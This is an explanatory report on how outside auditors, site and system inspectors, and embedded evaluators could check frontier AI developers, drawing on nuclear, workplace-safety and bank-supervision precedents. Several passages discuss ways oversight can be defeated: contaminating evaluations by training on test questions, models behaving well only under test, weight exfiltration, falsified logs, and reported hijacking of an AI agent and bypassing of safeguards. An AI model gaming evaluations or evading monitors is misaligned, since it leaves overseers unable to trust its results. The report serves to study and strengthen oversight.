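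Giving auditors more access also creates more chances for leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with a third party. Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors work on site, recording which files they open and splitting sensitive material among different members of the team. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. The final report should list whatever the auditors left out and explain why.

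Few organisations have all the skills needed for such an audit. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation firms such as METR highly for their knowledge of AI, but find they have no experience of compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms have that experience but know less about AI. Pairing the two kinds of firm would fill the gaps, although each might then blame the other for a missed problem. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

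### Sampling decisions

A large developer's staff may make thousands of decisions a year that its safety rules cover, such as rating a risk, granting access to a model or allowing an exception. Auditors cannot reconstruct them all, so they obtain a list and check a random sample against the rules that applied.

Suppose staff broke the rules in 5% of a large set of decisions, and auditors draw 59 of those decisions at random. Each has a 95% chance of having followed the rules, so the chance that all 59 did is 0.95 to the power of 59, or a little under 5%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one violation, whether the full set holds 5,000 decisions or 50,000.

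If a set of 200 decisions contains a single violation, a random sample of 59 has a 29.5% chance (59 in 200) of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditors would have to examine 190 of the 200. In a much larger set that also has one violation per 200 decisions, a sample of 59 would have only about a 25.6% chance of including at least one, and the auditors would need a sample of 598 to reach 95%.

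A clean sample also can't show that every decision followed the rules. If 59 decisions from a large set are all sound, the auditors can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 5%. If eight of Larkfield's 200 decisions broke the rules, a sample of 59 would miss all eight more than one time in 20.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every violation in their sample. If the records are so tidy that only one violation in five looks wrong, a true rate of 5% is as hard to detect as a rate of 1% would otherwise be, and the chance that a sample of 59 reveals anything drops to about 45%. A decision that someone left off the list cannot appear in the sample. People who hide a violation tend to either improve the paperwork or keep the decision out of it.

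Audits are therefore much better at finding recurring weaknesses than rare, concealed acts. Auditors can improve their chances by not relying entirely on random sampling. Larkfield made only six release decisions in the year, so they should read all six files and every recorded exception to a serious safeguard, and sample only from the routine decisions. This helps them find rare violations that are on record, but they depend on a stray log entry or on someone telling them to find an act that nobody recorded.

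### Interviews and tests of controls

Employees can tell auditors things that no document contains, such as which approvals people regard as a formality. But they may also keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and doubt that speaking up would change anything. Staff whose pay depends on the company's value also share an interest in a smooth release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help, as can a clear statement from management of what employees may tell the auditors. Auditors can also ask people in different teams about the same decision and compare their accounts with the dated records.

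Auditors test a control by checking whether it works in practice. They might follow one release from the first test result to the final signature, watching each person do their part, or ask the company to rehearse its response to an incident. At the second AI Assurance Level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors also repeat a sample of the company's model evaluations to check whether staff ran them as described and whether they reported only the favourable results.

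Repeating evaluations is useful only if the developer cannot prepare the model for the auditors' questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these questions without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive marker text among the questions to help reveal later whether a model was trained on them. They can write down their measures and standards of success before seeing any results, so that nobody adjusts the standards to fit. A good score still has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results reveal much about a model outside the test settings. Auditors should therefore not treat a model's good behaviour in a test as evidence that the company would have caught bad behaviour.

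### From draft findings to follow-up

Auditors show their draft findings to the company, which may know of evidence they missed. Larkfield might produce a memo that the auditors had recorded as absent, but it shouldn't be able to have "weak" changed to "developing". Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct errors and add context at set points in the process, and including their objections in the final record where appropriate. Unresolved disputes would go to arbitration or a similar procedure, so that the company could not delay the report by arguing.

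The audit report should state its scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. The public would get a summary, which the auditors would confirm is fair. The least a company could tell the public is that a review took place. Homewood and colleagues note that disclosing only this gives outsiders very little assurance and may leave the company with little incentive to fix what the reviewers found.

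Follow-up depends on what the company may do while a fault remains unfixed. Homewood and colleagues consider letting it carry on as before, making it delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or making it delay them until it complies in every area. The second option appears in their more ambitious proposals. Its advantage is that an untested safeguard against weapons misuse could hold up a release, but a missing signature on a minor form would not. Auditors of AI companies could keep a public list of unfinished recommendations, as inspectors general do, but they should test each fix before removing the recommendation from the list. If Larkfield says that it now records every exception, the auditors need to check a new sample of exceptions from after the change.

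### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by the access auditors get, the time they spend and the assumptions they have to make. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business with a commercial interest in better information about AI risks.

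| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Usually weeks | Months | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Partial access to model internals; logs, decision records, samples of computing records; interviews across teams | Full access to all models; any process or decision open to examination | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced visits by several teams |
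| **What auditors assume** | Most of the company's statements are true | The sampled areas are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, and no wholly new method of evasion |
| **What they can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
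| **What they may miss** | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Evasion by means that the designers never foresaw |
| **Rough cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

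Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A company might count as most advanced if, in the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets.

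Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Auditors at these levels have to show that nothing important is missing, which is difficult because a small act can have large effects. For example, an employee could switch off a safeguard or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditors would also need to examine valuable secrets without creating a new way to steal them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out technology that lets each side keep its material hidden from the other during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

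AAL-2 seems a sensible target because it is the lowest level at which auditors rely mainly on their own evidence. But the row of assumptions is more informative than the grade. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a good AAL-2 report gives limited reassurance to a reader who doubts that about a particular developer. The grades also combine access, duration and breadth in a single number, so two AAL-2 audits could examine quite different parts of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches that need more rigorous definition.

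### When a finding expires

An audit report soon goes out of date because the company it describes keeps changing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases arrive roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company audited once a year would release about three major models between reports.

To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues propose validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for a finding to hold. Each certificate would also list the kinds of change that call for a new examination, and the company would have to tell the auditors about changes in advance. A failed condition might only lower the certificate's grade until the auditors had looked again. Aviation authorities already require something similar, in that an organisation must apply to amend its approval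 when a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

At Larkfield, the auditors might conclude that the company isolates its test machines from the internet, provided it keeps using the same three clusters and software server. If Larkfield rents a fourth cluster in May, the auditors must check isolation again, but they need not repeat their interviews about who approves a release. A serious incident might call for a wider review, because it could show that a control that looked sound on paper had failed.

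Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, which set how large an error must be to affect a reader's decision, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every edit to a model's instructions cancelled the certificate, no certificate would stay valid for long. With a high threshold, though, a company could make a large change through a series of small edits. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. That suggests strict conditions and short validity periods for claims about a model's behaviour, and longer validity periods for claims about who holds authority.

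### What internal audit adds

Companies can also employ their own auditors. Internal audit dates to the 1930s and is now normal in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The head of internal audit proposes an audit plan based on the organisation's main risks, and the board approves it. The team reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should consider the same arrangement, perhaps with outside specialists working under an internal head.

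Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to company information and are present all year. They can examine unreleased models that staff already use. At Larkfield, they could check the list of network exceptions every month and might notice the engineer's open route in March, while the logs still existed. Gomez and colleagues particularly favour audits of the systems and decisions around a model, which cover more of the risks than tests of the model alone.

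But internal auditors work for the company. The board that approves their plan may have chosen speed over caution, and outsiders usually have no right to read their reports. Gomez and colleagues note an earlier warning that real independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. Hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit would help only partly, because the firm would still report to the board.

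Internal audit is most useful to outsiders as a source of evidence. External auditors can repeat some of its checks and, if the results match, rely on it for routine matters. They should also ask which of its warnings the managers overruled. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies run an internal review first and fix what it finds, which saves time and improves safety. The external auditors should still see the original findings, because otherwise they will see the company only as it is after the fixes.

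### Random audits and deterrence

Audits can change behaviour before anyone reads a report. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Economists have also studied the effects of audits, including in Olken's 2007 field experiment on Indonesian village roads and Avis, Ferraz and Finan's 2018 study of randomly audited Brazilian municipalities. When places are chosen for audit at random, they resemble the unaudited places on average, so the audits probably explain any later difference in behaviour.

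A handful of AI companies cannot provide that kind of comparison. If a regulator picked three of six developers at random for an audit, one unusual company could determine the result. The other three would also be watching and might change their own conduct. An effect measured on road projects or town halls also cannot be assumed to be the same size for companies with far more money and technical skill than their auditors.

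Random selection could still work within a company. Auditors could announce that they will examine some decisions in full, but select them at random only after staff have made them and closed the records, so that nobody knows in advance which records will be examined. Larkfield has many teams, so it could also run a small experiment by telling a random half of them that auditors will check every network exception, then comparing violations in the two halves. It would have to count violations from the network logs rather than the teams' own records, because teams that expect a check may improve only their paperwork.

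## What can an inspection of a site or a system establish?

An inspection can establish the condition of one thing at the time inspectors looked at it. At an AI developer, this may be a site, such as a data centre, or a system, which here means one model or one deployed product with its safeguards. Site inspectors examine machines, doors and networks to find out where a model's weights are, who could copy them, and whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. System inspectors give the model questions and tasks and try to get past its safeguards. The model at Larkfield, the fictional developer, could do well in all of these system tests even if a contractor's laptop held an unprotected copy of it, because the tests don't check where the weights are stored.

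Some findings go stale much sooner than others. The last column of the table gives rough judgements.

| Object | What inspectors check | Access they need | When the finding goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data centre** | Number and type of chips, power use, and whether the computing jobs match the developer's account | Entry to the building, serial numbers, meter readings, job logs | Months for the hardware, hours for the jobs running on it |
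| **Security of the weights** | Where the copies are, who can reach them, and whether an attempted theft sets off an alarm | Storage and access records, and permission to attempt a break-in | When staff make another copy or change a permission |
| **Isolation of test machines** | Every route out of the network, including indirect ones | Network settings, and a machine inside from which to try to send data out | At the next change to the network |
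| **Model without safeguards** | Dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software | A version without filters or trained refusals, and enough computing power to test it fully | When the developer retrains it, or someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities |
| **Deployed product** | Whether the safeguards stop misuse, and whether an outsider can take control of the product | The version customers use, ideally with details of how the safeguards work | At the next update, or when a new method of attack appears |

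### How nuclear inspectors check a site

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years to check that states do not divert material into weapons. According to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the US non-profit NTI, a national body first measures the nuclear material that the country receives, produces, ships and loses. The state then declares its material and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors make routine visits to verify the declarations and ad hoc visits to check the first report and any later changes. The IAEA can also call for a special inspection when it considers the state's information inadequate.

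To verify the accounts, inspectors divide a facility into areas and calculate how much material each should hold by adding arrivals to the opening stock and subtracting departures. If an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 300 kg, then 400 kg should remain. A shortfall could come from theft or measurement error. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty at 1–10% for measurements that leave the material intact and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis. At 2%, the uncertainty on 400 kg is 8 kg, roughly the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Laboratory analysis at 0.2% would cut the uncertainty to 0.8 kg.

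Inspectors cannot send everything to a laboratory, so they also seal containers and install cameras, which reduces how often they have to measure the same material. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025. It also verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, so most of the monitoring happens while no inspector is present.

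The IAEA bases the frequency of its visits on how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. According to its training slides, the goal is to detect a diversion within one month for fresh material that is directly usable in a weapon, three months if such material has been in a reactor, and 12 months for material that would need much more processing. AI regulators could reason the same way, but their intervals would be much shorter because a thief can run stolen weights as soon as the copy is complete and suitable hardware is available.

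The IAEA gives advance notice of many of its inspections. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, calls them "hardly 'surprising'" and quotes the standard agreement between the IAEA and a state, which requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for the rest. The IAEA can also inspect some facilities without notice.

### Searching for what a state has not declared

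After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared facilities every year and had missed almost all of it (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Its inspectors had been checking Iraq's list of sites and materials, which was incomplete. Auditors have the same difficulty when an AI developer supplies the list of its own models.

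In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may also take environmental samples outside declared locations, because nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove.

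The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit places outside their routine checks, either to confirm that a state is not hiding nuclear material or activities, or to resolve a question about its declaration. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. Two hours' notice is enough for another place on a site where they are already carrying out an inspection or design check, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that they may give less in exceptional circumstances.

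The host can ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see so that they can answer their question without learning trade secrets or weapons designs. NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a summary from the US nuclear security agency, lists arranging managed access and protecting confidential information among the IAEA's obligations. For private sites in the United States, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* also requires the government to first give the owner, operator or person in charge written notice. An AI company might accept similar terms. For example, inspectors could confirm that a file holds the declared model without seeing the weights.

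Inspectors have rarely used complementary access. The IAEA (2015) counted 78 such visits in 2014, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and design checks. The right to make these visits may still discourage cheating, but only if the state believes inspectors could use it at any time.

Inspectors can also lose access when it matters most. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran for safety reasons when military attacks on the country's nuclear facilities began in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). On 30 July, more than a month after the attacks ended, it wrote to remind Iran of the agency's goal of detecting within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Its Director General had offered to discuss how inspectors might get into the damaged sites (IAEA, 2025).

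### What inspectors could count at an AI company

AI has no equivalent of plutonium, but developers do need chips, electricity and computing time, and inspectors can measure all of these.

AI chips are expensive physical objects with serial numbers, and a large training run needs thousands of them working together. Inspectors could compare the chips in a building with the maker's sales records. But a company can switch the same chips from serving customers to training an undeclared model within a day, so a count shows only how much computing the company could do.

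Electricity use is hard to disguise, because a large data centre needs a grid connection and cooling equipment that is visible from outside. A heavy load would contradict a company's claim that a hall was idle, but inspectors could not tell from the load whether the company was training a declared model or a hidden one.

Computing logs are the most informative of the three and the easiest to falsify. They record who ran which job, on how many chips and for how long, but the developer's own software usually writes them. When a developer rents chips from another company, that company has a second set of records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses an earlier proposal for such providers to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. A provider's records would help with Larkfield's third cluster, which it rents, but not with the two it owns.

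Inspectors could use these measurements to check whether the logs account for all of a cluster's computing time. Suppose Larkfield's rented cluster has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The logs account for 6.9 million, including idle time and repairs, so 300,000 are missing. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, the missing time was enough for about 4.3 × 10²³ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 23 times what the missing time allowed. If the rest of the log is accurate, inspectors can rule out a hidden training run of that size on this cluster in that month, but someone could still have used the missing hours to retrain an existing model for hacking.

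Ansari argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. He suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training calculations in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that uses these methods. The figures are illustrative, but if he is even roughly right, inspectors who look only for huge training runs will miss some dangerous systems. They would also miss small models running on ordinary computers outside data centres.

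### Where the nuclear comparison fails

An inventory would not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original unchanged. With plutonium, careful accounts should eventually show that some is missing. Inspectors of AI systems therefore have to look for evidence of copying in access records and network traffic, or try to prevent it by checking who has permission to read the files.

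Advance notice also undermines inspections much more for AI than for nuclear sites. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The two hours' notice that the Additional Protocol allows in some cases is enough to send about nine such models elsewhere. An engineer can close an open route to the internet in seconds, as Larkfield's engineer could have done in March if inspectors had called from the gate. Workers at a nuclear site need time to move heavy equipment, and sampling may still find traces afterwards, whereas a changed software setting leaves a trace only if a log recorded it and nobody has altered the log.

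For this reason, shorter notice is less useful for AI than evidence recorded before anyone gives notice. A developer could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each model and its settings. This short code changes if the file does, so inspectors could later check whether the live version still matched, much as the IAEA uses seals. The developer could also continuously copy its network and access logs to the same body, so that staff could not rewrite them later. These logs would serve a similar purpose to the IAEA's cameras. Resident inspectors might notice changes that no log captures.

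Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run, and finds that 15 rest on technology that commercial providers already operate. But he judges that this holds only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited or moderate skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

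Site inspectors can be most confident about things that take a long time to change, such as the layout of a building or the number of chips in it. Their most useful evidence about security often comes from trying to break in. Reaching the model weights proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt shows only that the inspectors' team could not find one in the time it had, and foreign spies may have more time and better tools.

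### Tests of a model or product

System inspectors face a similar imbalance. One successful attempt to get dangerous help from a product refutes the claim that its safeguards always work, but a long run of failed attempts doesn't prove it. As with a clean audit sample, if 300 independent attempts all fail, inspectors can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under that, attackers who try 10,000 times would still succeed almost 100 times. Attackers also share and improve their methods, so their later attempts may succeed more often than the testers' did.

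The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Ansari points out that a modest model can become powerful when software gives it tools and memory and lets it work through a task in a loop. Testers who ask single questions may conclude that a model cannot break into a network, even though it could with tools and a day of computing time. Their report should state the tools and computing power they used, and readers should treat a model's failure as evidence about that level of effort.

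Two government bodies do much of this work: the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Both test models by agreement with developers, often before release. In May 2026 CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). CAISI concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The UK institute covers these too, and also studies how well safeguards resist attack and how models behave without exact instructions.

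Some published findings from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have led to quick repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take control of ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for the user. OpenAI said it fixed the flaw within one business day. That December the UK institute reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the best-protected ones took its experts far longer. Both bodies later examined models released in 2026, and developers still decided for themselves what to change.

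A dangerous ability is harder to deal with than a flaw. The developer can restrict who uses the model or add safeguards, but it can't simply remove a skill that also makes the model useful for legitimate work. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks. Hatheway objects that the public should not have to depend on a few executives' judgement for such decisions.

She is also sceptical of current government testing. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and she concludes that its evaluations are not independent of industry influence. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no example of a result that CAISI softened. Her argument about consequences is stronger. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review of new models before release, but a bad result would not necessarily have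 blocked a release. A company that can refuse a test or ignore its result has agreed to less than a nuclear operator does under a treaty. The EU, unlike CAISI, has given itself legal powers to examine models.

### When the threat of inspection deters

Inspectors cannot look at everything, so regulators also hope that the threat of a visit will keep companies honest. A simple calculation gives the condition for this. A company that breaks a rule gains something, such as an earlier release. It pays a penalty only if inspectors come and also notice the breach. The threat should deter the company if

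inspection probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a breach brings a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10 if caught, in the same units of money, and inspectors who visit have a 0.5 chance of noticing it. The expected penalty from each visit is then 5, so the probability of a visit in a given year must be above 0.2 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

That would be difficult in most industries. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has the resources to visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces it is responsible for, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). At an inspection rate of 1%, with the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 200 times the gain. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could inspect all of them every year.

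Detection is likely to be the harder part. The open route at Larkfield existed for two days, so an inspector who came on a random day of the year and checked only the current settings would have a 2 in 365 chance of finding it. Even if the visit were certain to happen, the penalty would have to exceed 182.5 times the gain to deter. If a reliable log kept a record of the open route and inspectors always read it, the chance of detection would be close to 1, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough. Rules on keeping logs may therefore help regulators more than extra visits would.

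The calculation also assumes that a company keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. If the regulator can take the gain away as well, for example by withdrawing the early release, the company loses 11 instead of 10 when caught, and the required inspection probability falls to about 0.18. Wrongful findings raise the required probability, because obeying the rule then saves the company from only part of the expected penalty. If inspectors would penalise an innocent company in one visit out of ten, the effective detection probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the required inspection probability rises to 0.25.

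More frequent inspections cannot deter every breach. If an inspection has a 0.5 probability of detecting a breach and the penalty is 10, the expected penalty is only 5 even when an inspection is certain, which will not deter a company that expects to gain more than 5. Executives who believe that the first company to build a much more capable model will dominate the industry might value a few months' lead at far more than any fine. Fines are also limited in practice by what a company can pay. Regulators could use other penalties, such as halting a company's releases or prosecuting its managers.

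The formula leaves out harm to others. If the gain and the penalty are the same, it treats a breach that leads to the theft of dangerous weights like one that delays some paperwork. It also assumes that the company knows the odds and chooses deliberately. The engineer who opened Larkfield's route wanted to fix a failing test and probably never thought about fines. An inspector could still have helped by finding the fault, but the formula does not include that benefit.

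### Random inspections in California

Evidence from workplace safety suggests that such help can matter. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with an interval from 8.3% to 51.3%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

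The study of workplace inspections took its injury figures from insurance claims instead of the employers' own injury logs. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise even when the workplace gets safer. AI regulators should expect the same effect in incident reports. A developer that reports more incidents in the year after an inspection may just be recording more of them.

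Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor rated its evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not know the exact list from which the regulator had randomly selected firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so a real effect is likely, but some other difference between them could explain part of the result.

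A larger study of the federal programme used a true lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, and covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate may be too low, because within the next three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not chosen. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect of 9% fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years.

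Both studies measured what happened at workplaces after an inspection. Levine acknowledged that the California method could not measure how far the threat of a visit changed behaviour elsewhere, so that study doesn't test the deterrence condition. The improvement may have come from repairs that inspectors ordered, from their advice, or from managers paying more attention to safety. An AI developer could benefit in the same ways, but AI inspectors have much less experience of which faults lead to accidents than workplace inspectors, who can rely on decades of knowledge about machine guards and falls.

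### Inspectors' discretion in Gujarat

Choosing sites at random is fair and hard to predict, but inspectors who know an industry can often choose better. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran an experiment with an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

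The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it had discretion, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers built a model of the regulator's choices and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the researchers measured the small effect of the extra visits directly in the experiment.

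Similarly, Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where machine learning predicted that inspections would prevent the most. The predictions were based on records of many past inspections and injuries, which no AI regulator has yet. A regulator could begin with signs of trouble that it can already observe, such as a gap in the computing logs, a rushed release or complaints from staff.

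Discretion also carries risks, despite the Gujarat result. An inspector who chooses where to go can avoid a powerful company or accept a bribe to stay away, and a company that learns what attracts inspectors can hide it. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found that the regulator knew little about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator could let its inspectors choose most visits and assign the rest by lottery. The random visits would find fewer serious breaches at first, but the regulator would learn from them what its inspectors were overlooking.

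## What do evaluators stationed inside a company add?

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer for a long period, with access to staff and internal systems. Such a person can check the company far more often than a visiting inspector. At Larkfield, the fictional developer, a single visit on a random day would almost certainly have missed the two-day open route to the internet. A weekly check of the network settings would have had a 2 in 7 chance of finding it, and a daily check would have found it. An embedded evaluator can also watch staff argue over a release decision, whereas an auditor usually reads the signed memo months later.

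### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and normally keeps at least two at each site. Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff are not allowed to warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The residents report to an NRC regional office, which publishes most of their findings and can begin enforcement.

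The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have long stationed teams of examiners at the largest US banks. The Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Examiners of national banks can question officers under oath. Banks can also show regulators legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes a common reason for refusing access. Unlike the NRC, bank regulators keep most of their findings secret.

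People who work beside the same managers for years may come to share their view of what is normal. The NRC therefore normally moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years, and bank regulators commonly rotate their lead examiners after about five. Federal law also requires senior bank examiners to wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job with a bank they supervised.

These safeguards have a mixed record. Resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio during the years when leaking boric acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Plant workers found the hole in March 2002, when only a thin steel lining still held back the coolant. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier leaks of this kind.

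The New York Fed's examiners at JPMorgan did not prevent a trading loss of more than $6 billion in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the examiners had identified risks in the trading unit in 2008 but never carried out the full examination that colleagues had recommended. The team had also lost much of its knowledge of the unit through staff turnover and a reorganisation, so rotation can itself weaken supervision. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request and found that examiners often deferred to the banks.

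There is some evidence that close supervision helps. A 2020 study by New York Fed economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that ranked lower in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and they grew no more slowly. But the study measured supervisors' attention in general, so it cannot show how much of the benefit depends on stationing supervisors inside the bank. The economists also worked for one of the supervisors.

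### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to commit his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That went well beyond the evaluations of its models that OpenAI had described as outside assessment a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

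A few days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a wider role for embedded evaluators, who are to watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for the evaluators' access or reports.

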